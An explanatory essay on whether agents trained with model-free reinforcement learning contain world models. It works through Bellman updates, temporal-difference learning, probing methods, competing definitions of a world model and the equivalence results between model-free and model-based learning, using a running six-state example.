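# Do model-free reinforcement learning agents contain world models? How to judge the claim

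## Model-free and model-based learning, and the question about trained agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward by trial and error, without being shown the correct actions. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot or, in neuroscientists' models, a rat in a maze. When the agent acts, the environment changes and the agent receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it will collect more reward in future.

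Researchers sort reinforcement learning algorithms into model-based and model-free. Model-based algorithms use a model of the environment, which is a description of what is likely to follow from each action. Programmers may supply the model, or the algorithm may estimate it from experience. Model-free algorithms use no such description and adjust estimates of future reward, or the agent's tendencies to act, from experience alone. Both names refer to the training procedure, so an agent trained with a model-free algorithm, especially one built from a large neural network, might still contain a model of its environment that nobody put there.

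### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, defines by five components:

- a set of states, such as the positions in a board game;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward for each step;
- a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which fixes how much future reward counts against present reward.

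The transition function is trivial in chess, where a move leads to exactly one position, but in backgammon it assigns probabilities to several possible positions because of the dice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can reason about the future without a record of the past.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step ahead and 8.1 two steps ahead. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three interpretations of γ. The agent may simply prefer earlier rewards, the task may have a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, or γ may be a technical device that makes learning less noisy. The third interpretation fits the common practice of discounting rewards during training but not when evaluating the trained agent.

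An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, written π(a|s) when the rule gives probabilities. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted future reward the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the discounted future reward the agent can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Values therefore depend on the policy as well as the environment. Jensen illustrates this with a small grid called cliffworld. The agent starts in one corner, loses 1 point per step, loses 100 if it walks off a cliff and gains 50 at the goal. Under a random policy, squares beside the cliff have low value even when they are close to the goal, because the agent often walks off the edge. Under the best policy the agent never falls, and the same squares have high value.

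The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In words: the value of a state is the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. The first sum averages over the actions that the policy may pick, the second over the states that may follow. To recompute a value from the right-hand side is to perform a Bellman update. The corresponding expression for a single action is

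Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

A small environment with six states in two chains illustrates all of this. State 1 leads to state 3, which leads to state 5, where the agent receives a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4, which leads to state 6, where the reward is 1. All other rewards are zero, the episode ends after state 5 or state 6, and γ is 0.9. Each state offers a single action, "go on", so the agent's only choice is whether to start in state 1 or state 2. The Bellman equation gives V(5) = 10, V(3) = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and V(1) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. On the other chain, V(6) = 1, V(4) = 0.9 and V(2) = 0.81, so the agent should start in state 1.

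### Learning the values from experience

That calculation used the transition function: it relied on knowing that 3 follows 1 and 5 follows 3. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 1988, reaches the same values without it. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm makes the change

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one computed from the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state. The learning rate α sets what fraction of this error the algorithm corrects. Plaat calls the method model-free because P does not appear in the formula.

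With a learning rate of 1 and all values starting at zero, three passes along the first chain are enough:

| After pass | V(1) | V(3) | V(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first pass, the agent leaves states 1 and 3 before it has met any reward, so only V(5) changes. On the second pass, it steps from state 3 into a state that it now values at 10, and V(3) rises to 9. V(1) first rises on the third pass. A smaller learning rate gives the same result more slowly. With α = 0.5, V(1) is only about 1.01 after three passes. The values in the second chain change in the same way and settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

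Where transitions are random, averaging over experiences replaces the weighting by P in the Bellman equation. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with probability 0.7 to a state with value 10 and otherwise to a state with value 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, each experience moves the estimate towards 9 or towards 0, and over many small updates it settles around 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. The environment's probabilities affect this estimate but can't be recovered from it, because an action that always led to a state with value 7 would also end up at 6.3.

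State values alone do not tell an agent what to do. To act on them it must know which action leads to which state. The temporal-difference agent in Jensen's simulations accordingly picks its actions with the help of a one-step model: for every available action it computes r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) and takes the largest. So a model-free learning rule can sit inside an agent that does use a model when it acts. (In the six-state example the choice is between the starting states themselves, and the difficulty disappears.)

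Q-learning, from Christopher Watkins's work of 1989, removes the need for that one-step model by learning a value for every action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The agent then looks up the Q-values of its current state and takes the action with the highest value. This procedure converges on the best policy if the agent gets endless experience of every state and action and the learning rate shrinks towards zero. But learning is slower. In Jensen's cliffworld, the Q-learner needed more episodes than the agent with the one-step model because it had to learn about each action separately, while the other agent could pool what it learned from different actions that led to the same square.

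A third kind of model-free method adjusts the policy directly rather than choosing actions by their estimated values. It makes actions more probable when reward follows them. Many current systems combine the two approaches, using one network to output actions and another to estimate values that guide the first network's training.

### Computing the values from a model

A model-based agent in the six-state example stores something else. It has a list of successors (1 to 3, 3 to 5, 2 to 4, 4 to 6) and a list of rewards (10 at state 5, 1 at state 6). It may have them from a programmer, or it may have compiled them by counting: if an action led to a certain state in 7 tries out of 10, the estimated probability is 0.7. To choose a starting state it follows each chain forward and adds up the discounted reward:

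from state 1: 0 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 8.1

from state 2: 0 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.81

In richer environments, the agent must consider several actions at each step and several outcomes of each action, so the calculation becomes a tree that grows exponentially with depth. With four possible moves per step, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten moves. Practical programs therefore cut the search short. One common scheme looks ahead a few steps and then uses stored, model-free values for the states where it stops, which combines the two kinds of learning in a single decision.

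Besides looking ahead when it chooses an action, an agent can use a model to compute values in advance. Value iteration, which Plaat describes, applies Bellman updates to every state, using the known transition function, until the values stop changing. The result is a table of values like the one that temporal-difference learning produces. If an engineer then deleted the model, the agent would choose its actions from cached values, even though its training had been purely model-based.

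Jensen compared the two approaches in cliffworld. An agent that learned the transition and reward functions and searched for a path at each decision needed less experience than a Q-learner to find a good policy, but much more computing time per episode. The better method therefore depends on whether experience or computation is scarcer, which is one reason neuroscientists suspect that animals use both.

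In the six-state example, both learners arrive at values of 8.1 for state 1 and 0.81 for state 2, and both choose to start in state 1, so that choice alone can't distinguish them. The model-free learner holds only the six values, with no record of which state follows which. The transitions can't be recovered from these values. State 1's value could be 8.1 because it leads to state 3, whose value of 9 is multiplied by 0.9, or because it pays 8.1 at once and ends the episode. The model-based learner holds the successors and the rewards, and can calculate the six values from them whenever it needs to. The two learners behave differently only when somebody changes the rewards or the transitions.

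### From tables to networks

It is easy to see what an agent has stored in a table. Most interesting environments have too many states for a table, so programmers use a neural network instead. The network is a function with adjustable weights that takes a state as input and outputs values or action probabilities. Because all states share the same weights, learning about one screen of a video game also changes the estimates for similar screens, including ones the agent has never seen.

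The training signal hardly changes. In deep Q-learning, the network version of Q-learning, the algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error

½ [ Q(s,a) − (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)) ]²

No term in this expression scores the network on a forecast of the next state or penalises it for making one. The expression constrains the Q-values at the output, but not how the network computes them.

In a game where the player must catch a falling ball with a paddle, the value of a screen depends on where the ball will land. One network might compute the landing point from the ball's position and direction and derive the value from that. Another might learn from millions of screens which arrangements of ball and paddle tend to precede reward. Both could reach a low error on their training screens, but only the first would represent the ball's dynamics. Training on reward alone can favour the first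 solution, since a general rule for the ball covers many screens compactly, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee it. The training code doesn't show which solution a network learned, and its weights are much harder to interpret than a table of six numbers.

### Tolman and Brooks

The disagreement over whether intelligent behaviour needs an inner model predates deep networks. In 1948 the American psychologist Edward Tolman published "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", which readers have generally taken to claim that a rat in a maze learns the layout and not just a chain of responses. The best-known evidence is latent learning. Rats that had explored a maze without food quickly learned the way to food once the experimenters put some there. Temporal-difference learning with values that start at zero cannot account for this. Without reward, the error in every update is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, so the agent's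 values would all still be zero when it left the maze. An agent that learned transitions as it explored would only need to add the location of the food. Jensen offers model-based learning as one plausible explanation of latent learning, though not the only one.

Scholars disagree about how far Tolman himself held the view now associated with him, though the dispute does not affect the results with rats. On the standard account, his article renounced behaviourism and opened the way to a psychology of inner representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this account reads later psychology back into the text and badly distorts it.

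The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposing side in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). His slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that an agent that can look at its surroundings at every moment does not need to carry a copy of them. Brooks drew support from the robotics of the preceding decade, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded a vehicle meant to follow a paved road by camera. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path along it, but the models were often absurdly wrong. Two teams then dropped the road model and got their vehicles to drive by picking out the road as a region of the camera image and steering to stay on it. Brooks held that such successes show only that an approach is sufficient for some behaviour, and he thought it too early to say what intelligence in general requires.

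Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) begin *General agents contain world models* with Brooks's position, which they think is largely supported by model-free agents that can now handle a wide range of tasks. They also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit world models during training, and perhaps even plan with them. If that evidence holds up, Brooks was right that engineers don't need to build in a model, but the trained agent may still have one.

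## What the claim that an agent has a world model can mean

The term "world model" has no agreed meaning, and some disputes over model-free agents arise because people use it differently. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) lists at least six kinds of research object now called world models, including video predictors, interactive simulators and programs that generate training data. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies the term to any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. By that definition, nearly every competent agent has a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives a much stricter definition, which requires the agent to model the environment's hidden state, how that state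 produces observations and how actions change it.

### Four claims about a trained agent

Somebody who says that a model-free agent has a world model may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Recoverable:** some procedure can compute the transition function from the agent's values or policy | The procedure returns probabilities close to the true ones | Good performance; a description of the agent "as if" it had a model |
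| **Encoded:** a simple decoder can read the dynamics from the agent's activations or weights | The decoder predicts transitions missing from its own training data, and does better than on raw inputs or an untrained network | High decoding accuracy alone; decoding of the present state |
| **Used:** behaviour depends on the encoded model | Altering an encoded transition changes the action as the altered transition predicts | Successful decoding; damage that merely makes the agent worse |
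| **Rolled forward in planning:** the agent evaluates predicted consequences of possible courses of action at the moment of choice | Candidate futures appear inside the agent before it acts, and altering them changes its choice | Far-sighted behaviour, which cached values also produce |

The "as if" entry in the first row refers to a point by Richens and colleagues. One can describe even an agent that acts at random as maximising some utility under some model of the world, but this description carries no information about the actual environment.

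The six-state example shows that the first claim implies little about the others. The model-free learner stores six numbers, the values of states 1 to 6 (8.1, 0.81, 9, 0.9, 10 and 1). These values do not determine the transitions by themselves, but an analyst can recover every transition from them if they also know the rewards, the discount factor and the fact that each state has at most one successor. For example, state 3 gives no reward, so its successor must have a value of 9 / 0.9 = 10, and only state 5 does. The same division for state 1 gives 8.1 / 0.9 = 9, which is the value of state 3.

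Whether the table encodes the transitions depends on how much of this work we let a decoder do. It is clearer that the agent doesn't use the transitions. If somebody changes the entry for state 5 from 10 to 0, the agent still starts in state 1, because it compares only V(1) with V(2). An agent that based its choice on the successor states would switch to state 2.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover models from the Q-values of trained agents. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned agent determines a model. They state that their theorem shows that the policy contains a model but leaves open whether the agent uses it, for planning or anything else.

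The later claims do not always need the earlier ones either. The model-based learner in the six-state example plans with its list of successors, but its policy is a single choice, "start in state 1", from which nobody could recover the transitions. Richens and colleagues likewise accept that if an agent has learned a model but plans badly with it, their procedure may miss what the agent knows, though a probe might find it.

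By the definitions above, a network must encode any model it uses. But it might depend on dynamics in a form that no simple decoder can read, so a failed probe does not rule out that the network uses a model. Planning requires predictions, but these can come from outside the network, as when a programmer gives a chess program the rules.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines an agent trained in the survival game Crafter with proximal policy optimisation, a model-free algorithm. The method is to alter one thing in an observed state, hold everything else fixed and record how the agent's value estimate changes. The paper concludes that the value function forms a world model, but this test establishes only the weaker claim that the value depends on the altered feature. The table of six values would also pass, because changing the observed state from 1 to 2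 lowers the estimate from 8.1 to 0.81, even though the table has no record of what follows either state.

### Representing the present and predicting the future

Many reported world models are representations of the present state, such as a robot's position on a floor plan or the pieces on a game board, whereas a model of dynamics predicts the state that will follow an action. A network that represents a ball's position and velocity has most of what it needs to work out the next position, but it may still lack the step that combines them.

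Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define the two separately. Let r(s) be the agent's internal code for state s, let f be the true transition (in a deterministic environment) and let f̂ be the learned one. The model is faithful if different states have different codes and if, for every state and action,

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

On the left, the model predicts the code of the next state from the code of the present state. On the right, the environment moves to the next state and the agent encodes it. The two codes should match.

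Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed that a probe for the present state can miss a failure of this condition. In a task where a cart must swing a pole upright, they gave a planner the true state as its representation and the true simulator as its model, then added noise to the simulated transitions. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the predictions got worse and reward fell.

They also found that an agent can perform well even when its model predicts badly. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which explicitly learn models, collected high reward even though their internal predictions diverged from what actually happened within a few steps. The three test environments were deliberately simple, so these results are counterexamples, not estimates of how common the problem is. They show that neither a successful state probe nor a high score establishes that an agent's model of the dynamics is accurate.

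A model of dynamics may also predict one step well but many steps poorly. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a predictor of single steps from a simulator that chains steps into usable sequences. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95 and one error spoils the rest, it gets a 20-step sequence right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

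### Two definitions that disagree

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition for the present state alone and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world w is a living room, and a camera α turns it into an image α(w). The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns these into motor commands. A modelling function φ maps the real room to something simpler, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if there is a decoder g such that, to a good approximation,

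g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In words, reading the position from the activations gives the same answer as looking it up in the room. Both g and φ must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, because otherwise one could pick any g, call its output a model and define φ to match.

Li and colleagues add three conditions to exclude uninteresting cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result. It is *emergent* if no equally simple function of the network's output gives the same result, which excludes a network whose task is to output its position. It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. They illustrate the last condition with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative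 text when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

Richens and colleagues use the definition common in reinforcement learning. For them a world model is any approximation P̂ of the transition function whose error has a bound ε:

|P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)| ≤ ε

They expressly set aside representations of the environment's state alone.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's network computes the robot's position from the camera image and then applies a stored rule for that position, such as turning left or going straight. If an experimenter edits the encoded position, the network outputs the command for the new position. The network therefore meets all three of Li and colleagues' conditions, provided that the position is not obvious from either the image or the command. But no part of the network predicts where a left turn will take the robot, and a single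 fixed set of rules is compatible with many transition functions, so the network has no world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues.

The opposite disagreement is also possible. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. Its predictions match the transition function exactly, which is all the inequality requires. But they consider it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game, because they care about how a system reaches its answers.

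### Why decoding can be too easy

A powerful enough decoder will find a model in almost anything. The table of six values is an extreme case. Its entries all differ, so a decoder can memorise that 8.1 goes with "state 3 next", 0.81 with state 4, 9 with state 5 and 0.9 with state 6. It then predicts every transition without error, but it would do equally well if the entries were random numbers, because the transitions are stored in the decoder. The analyst's division by 0.9 is different because the analyst fixed that rule without consulting the true transitions, and it would fail on random numbers. Richens and colleagues raise this worry about probes in general. When researchers train a probe on known answers, the world model may lie in the agent, the probe or the two together.

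*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives a more general argument. It treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Processing an input cannot add information about a property m, so the activations z can contain no more of it than the input x:

I(z; m) ≤ I(x; m)

If the processing loses no information, a language network's internal representations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. The same reasoning applies to an agent that receives the whole board as input, even before training.

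Some inputs also contain the state in an easily readable form. If a program feeds an agent its coordinates, a linear probe will find a "map" in the first layer. A history of partial observations can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are enough to reconstruct a system with n dimensions. A pendulum has two dimensions, angle and speed, so five readings of the angle are enough. A network that receives those readings and represents the speed may have computed very little.

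Interventions alone do not remove the problem. In a common test, a researcher runs a network on one input, replaces the activations thought to hold some variable with those from a second input, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between activations and variables may be arbitrarily complex, any network can pass this test for any algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves the input and that the network solves the task.

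The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, which might matter little in practice. But Sutter and colleagues also found such maps by ordinary training. They used a task that requires identifying who receives an object in a sentence. In language models with random weights, complex maps reached 100% agreement with the proposed algorithm on held-out examples. Linear maps came close to that only in a fully trained model.

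### Controls

The first remedy is to restrict the decoder, usually to linear functions, but a linear decoder may miss information that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a disagreement among neuroscientists over whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive. It also cites small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear codes, though it reports no known example of such a code for a variable that affects the output of a pretrained large language model. In a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers first reported a non-linear code for the board, and others later found a linear one. A linear probe's failure is therefore weaker evidence that a network lacks the information than its success is that the network has it.

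The second remedy is a baseline. If a linear probe reads an agent's location correctly 95% of the time from its activations and 93% from the raw input, training accounts for very little of that accuracy. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline. Li and colleagues recommend a second comparison, with a random function whose output has as many dimensions as the activations, because a linear probe on a larger space has more parameters. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained the same probe after shuffling the correct answers, which gives the error to expect when activations and answers are unrelated.

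Researchers should also test the decoder on changes that were absent from its training data. A decoder that has memorised the successors of states 1, 2 and 3 has no basis for predicting the successor of state 4, whereas dividing by 0.9 still works. Tests of behaviour need the same precaution. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, although a consistent street map would have allowed it to find detours.

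Interventions become informative once the researcher has fixed a simple decoder and predicted a specific change in behavior. For example, if an agent encodes that a door leads to the hall, and the researcher edits that encoding so that the door leads to the kitchen, the agent should take that door when it is heading for the kitchen.

Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning, since only an agent that already has a causal world model would respond sensibly to such edits. The objection is sound if the researcher assumes that the agent will adapt, but weaker if the experiment tests whether it does, because the agent could fail to adapt.

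### Whether the agent must use the model

Philosophers have long disputed whether carrying information is enough for representation, and the same dispute applies to world models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes informational theories, which hold that it can be enough. On these theories, a network can represent the world in the same way that smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Probes are then directly relevant evidence, because they test what information a network carries. For example, one probe recovered the board state from a network trained on Othello with an error rate of 1.7%.

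Information can matter in practice even if the agent never uses it, which is another argument for this view. Letcher and colleagues decoded a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to given positions. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching given velocities, a task the original agent had never practised. Someone who wants to know what could be done with an agent's knowledge therefore has reason to count such a model as a world model.

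The strict view is based on the role of representations in explanation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The third criterion allows representations to explain errors. For example, the vacuum cleaner might hit a wall because its activations wrongly place it in the next room.

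Purely informational accounts have trouble explaining misrepresentation because a correlation cannot be wrong, as *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues. But not all philosophers who require that a system use the information accept Harding's third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to her first two and drops misrepresentation. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general.

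Li and colleagues give a simple reason to require that the agent use its world model. If half of a network's activations contained a perfect world model but the output depended only on the other half, a probe would find the model, but deleting it would change nothing the agent does. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that complex probes in particular may detect features that the network doesn't use. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) counts a record as part of an agent's world model only if the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. This is slightly weaker than requiring actual use, because it allows for knowledge that the agent uses only in some tasks.

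The permissive criterion suits the question of what training has put into a network. The strict criterion is the right one when a world model is supposed to explain why an agent copes with new situations, because information that no action depends on can't explain any action. However, it is harder to show that a network fails the strict criterion than that it meets it. Li and colleagues note that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, may read and write the same information at several layers, so an edit at one layer may have no effect even if the network depends on the model. An intervention that works is therefore good evidence that the network uses the model, but one that fails may only mean that the experimenter missed a copy of the information.

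## What the training algorithm does and does not settle

The label "model-free" applies only to the algorithm that trained an agent. Theorists have proposed exact definitions of it, and none restricts what a trained network may contain.

### Definitions by memory and by access

In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) acknowledge that it is difficult to state a strict rule separating model-free from model-based algorithms, so they define model-free algorithms by their memory use. With S states and A actions, a full transition table has S²A entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. They call an algorithm model-free if its memory use is always o(S²A), meaning that it becomes a vanishingly small fraction of the table's size as the environment grows.

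In an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a Q-learner stores 10,000 Q-values, while the transition table has 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 10 million entries. Strehl and colleagues' Delayed Q-learning keeps five items for each state and action (a Q-value, a running sum, a counter, a time stamp and a yes/no flag), for a total of 50,000, or half a percent of the table. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) still follows this convention and adds that the memory must stay small however many samples the algorithm has collected.

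An agent can save memory without needing much more experience. In terms of the number of states S and actions A, and ignoring logarithms, the number of steps on which Delayed Q-learning acts clearly worse than the best policy grows no faster than SA, whereas the transition table grows with S²A. Strehl and colleagues conclude that efficient reinforcement learning is possible without learning a model from experience. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a version of Q-learning that adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. Over a long run, the reward this version loses while learning is at most about √H times the theoretical minimum, where H is the number of steps in an episode, so the factor is about 5 for episodes of 25 steps.

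The memory criterion fails when a model is compact. If every action has exactly one outcome, a list of successors needs only SA entries, as many as the Q-table, so a learner that stored this list and planned with it would count as model-free. The problem is worse with neural networks, because a video game has so many possible screens that any practical network is far smaller than S²A, even one trained to predict the next screen.

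Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, therefore define model-free algorithms by their access to the state. The algorithm starts with a set G of candidate Q-functions or policies. When it reaches a state x, it can't inspect x directly and receives only the list

[ g(x,a) for every g in G and every action a ]

If two states produce the same list, the algorithm can't tell them apart.

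This restriction can greatly increase the number of attempts a learner needs. Sun and colleagues construct environments that work like a combination lock with d binary digits. The agent enters one digit per step, and the final state displays the combination with a mark on each wrong digit. The reward is 1 if there are no marks and 0 otherwise. A model-based learner that knows this general structure needs only one failed attempt, because the marks show which digits to change. A model-free learner might have one candidate Q-function for each possible combination. All these candidates output 1 for an unmarked final state and 0 for any other, so their outputs don't show which digits were wrong, and the learner has to keep trying combinations. With 20 digits, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

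But the gap depends on the choice of candidates. Sun and colleagues show that it disappears if G also contains Q-functions for other rewards, such as a reward for leaving the third digit unmarked, because the list then reveals the whole final state. With tables, G usually contains every possible Q-function, including, for each state, one that outputs 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The learner can therefore always work out which state it is in, so the definition excludes nothing.

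Deep Q-learning fits this definition too. Its updates need only the gradient of the Q-values, and comparing the network's outputs under slightly different weights gives that gradient. G is the set of all functions the network could compute. In a large network, that set includes functions that distinguish almost any two screens, so the restriction hides very little about the screen. The network may then build a representation of the dynamics from what it receives, and the algorithm would still be model-free by this definition.

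### Dyna and experience replay

Some procedures combine the two kinds of learning so closely that the labels stop being useful. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, applies one learning rule to both real and simulated experience. In its simplest form, the agent does the following after each step:

1. It makes a Q-learning update from the transition it has just experienced.
2. It records in a model which state and reward followed the action.
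3. It picks a recorded state and action at random, looks up the outcome and makes another Q-learning update as if this had just happened. It repeats this several times.

In the six-state example with a learning rate of 1, the temporal-difference learner needed three passes along the first chain before V(1) reached 8.1. After one pass, a Dyna learner has V(5) = 10 and has recorded that 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5. If it then happens to pick state 3 and then state 1, it sets V(3) to 9 and V(1) to 8.1 without another pass. Dyna uses a model in training, but the agent consults only its values when it acts.

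Deep Q-learning does something similar with a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′) from which the algorithm draws random batches for its updates. Researchers nonetheless call it model-free. Take the earlier example of an action whose estimated value settled around 6.3. If the buffer holds ten tries of it, of which seven led to the state with value 10 and three to the state with value 0, the average target for the update is (7 × 9 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 6.3. A model-based learner would estimate a probability of 0.7 from the same ten tries and compute 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. In general, for N recorded tries of action a in state s,

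(1/N) Σᵢ [ rᵢ + γ V(s′ᵢ) ] = r̂(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where r̂ is the average recorded reward and P̂(s′|s,a) is the share of tries that led to s′. Averaging over the buffer is therefore a Bellman update with an estimated transition function.

Delayed Q-learning also averages over a batch of recent outcomes, but it adds each outcome to a running sum and discards the successor state. If the successor's value changes later, the algorithm needs a new batch of experience, whereas a learner with a buffer can recompute the average from its records.

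In *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay* (2015), Harm van Seijen and Sutton prove that a model-free method with replay can produce exactly the same sequence of value functions as a model-based method. In *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides treat the replay buffer as a non-parametric model, one made up of the data themselves rather than fitted parameters. They argue that replay should do at least as well as a fitted model if the model is used only to generate transitions from states the agent has already seen. On Atari games, their replay-based agent learned more from a limited amount of play than earlier agents with fitted models.

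The usual reply, that a buffer has no information about actions the agent has not tried, does not separate models from non-models. The table of outcomes in the simplest Dyna also lacks this information, and everyone calls that table a model. If the agent has always turned right at a junction, neither the buffer nor the table records what lies to the left, whereas a fitted model will make a prediction. The reply therefore separates records of experience from models that generalise beyond them, and generalisation is what matters for planning a route the agent has never taken.

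The replay buffer is part of the training program, not the trained agent, and engineers can delete it when training ends without changing how the agent acts. So even if a replay buffer counts as a model, anyone who claims that the trained agent contains a world model must still show that the network has learned something from the buffer besides values.

### Equal values with and without a model

In the six-state example, the model-based and the model-free learner ended up with identical values. With tables, this is unsurprising. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write the Bellman equation for a fixed policy and all states at once as

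V = r + γPV

Here V lists the values of all states, r lists their expected rewards, and P is the table of transition probabilities under the policy. The equation has exactly one solution, which is the target of both kinds of learning.

Ronald Parr and colleagues proved a stronger result in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). The two kinds of learner compute the same values even when those values are only approximations, provided both use the same linear features. A feature is a number computed from the state, such as the distance to the nearest wall. Let Φ be a matrix with one row per state and one column per feature. The learner estimates the values as Φw, where w contains one weight per feature. Let D be a diagonal matrix that gives the importance of each state, for example how often the agent visits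 it.

After each step, linear temporal-difference learning changes w in proportion to the temporal-difference error times the features of the current state. Learning settles when these changes average to zero:

ΦᵀD (r + γPΦw − Φw) = 0

If we move the last term to the other side and multiply by (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹, we get

w = b + γFw

with b = (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀDr and F = (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀDPΦ. The inverse exists as long as no feature is redundant.

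The expressions for b and F are the standard formulas for weighted least-squares regression. The vector b gives the best linear prediction of the reward from the current features, and the matrix F gives the best linear prediction of the next state's features. A model-based learner would fit the same b and F, then add up the predicted rewards of all future steps. If that sum, b + γFb + γ²F²b + …, converges, it equals the w that the temporal-difference learner reaches without computing b or F.

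The first chain of the six-state example shows this with a single feature, which equals 1 in states 1, 3 and 5 and 0 after the episode ends. All three states have equal importance. The average reward is 10/3, so b = 3.33. In two of the three states the feature is still 1 at the next step, so F = 2/3. The model-based learner calculates

w = 3.33 / (1 − 0.9 × 2/3) = 8.33

For the temporal-difference learner, the error is 0.9w − w = −0.1w in states 1 and 3, and 10 − w in state 5. The three errors sum to zero when 1.2w = 10, which again gives w = 8.33.

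The model-free learner stores only the number 8.33, which is compatible with many models. With F = 0 and b = 8.33, the agent would receive one reward and the episode would end. With F = 1 and b = 0.833, it would receive a small reward at every step forever. So the theorem does not show that a model-free agent contains F, only that nobody can tell from the final values alone whether a model produced them.

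The learners behave differently when the task changes. If the reward in state 5 drops from 10 to 1, the model-based learner can replace b, keep F and calculate w = 0.83 at once, while the temporal-difference learner has to experience the new reward first. Chen and colleagues list reuse on new tasks as a notable advantage of learning a model.

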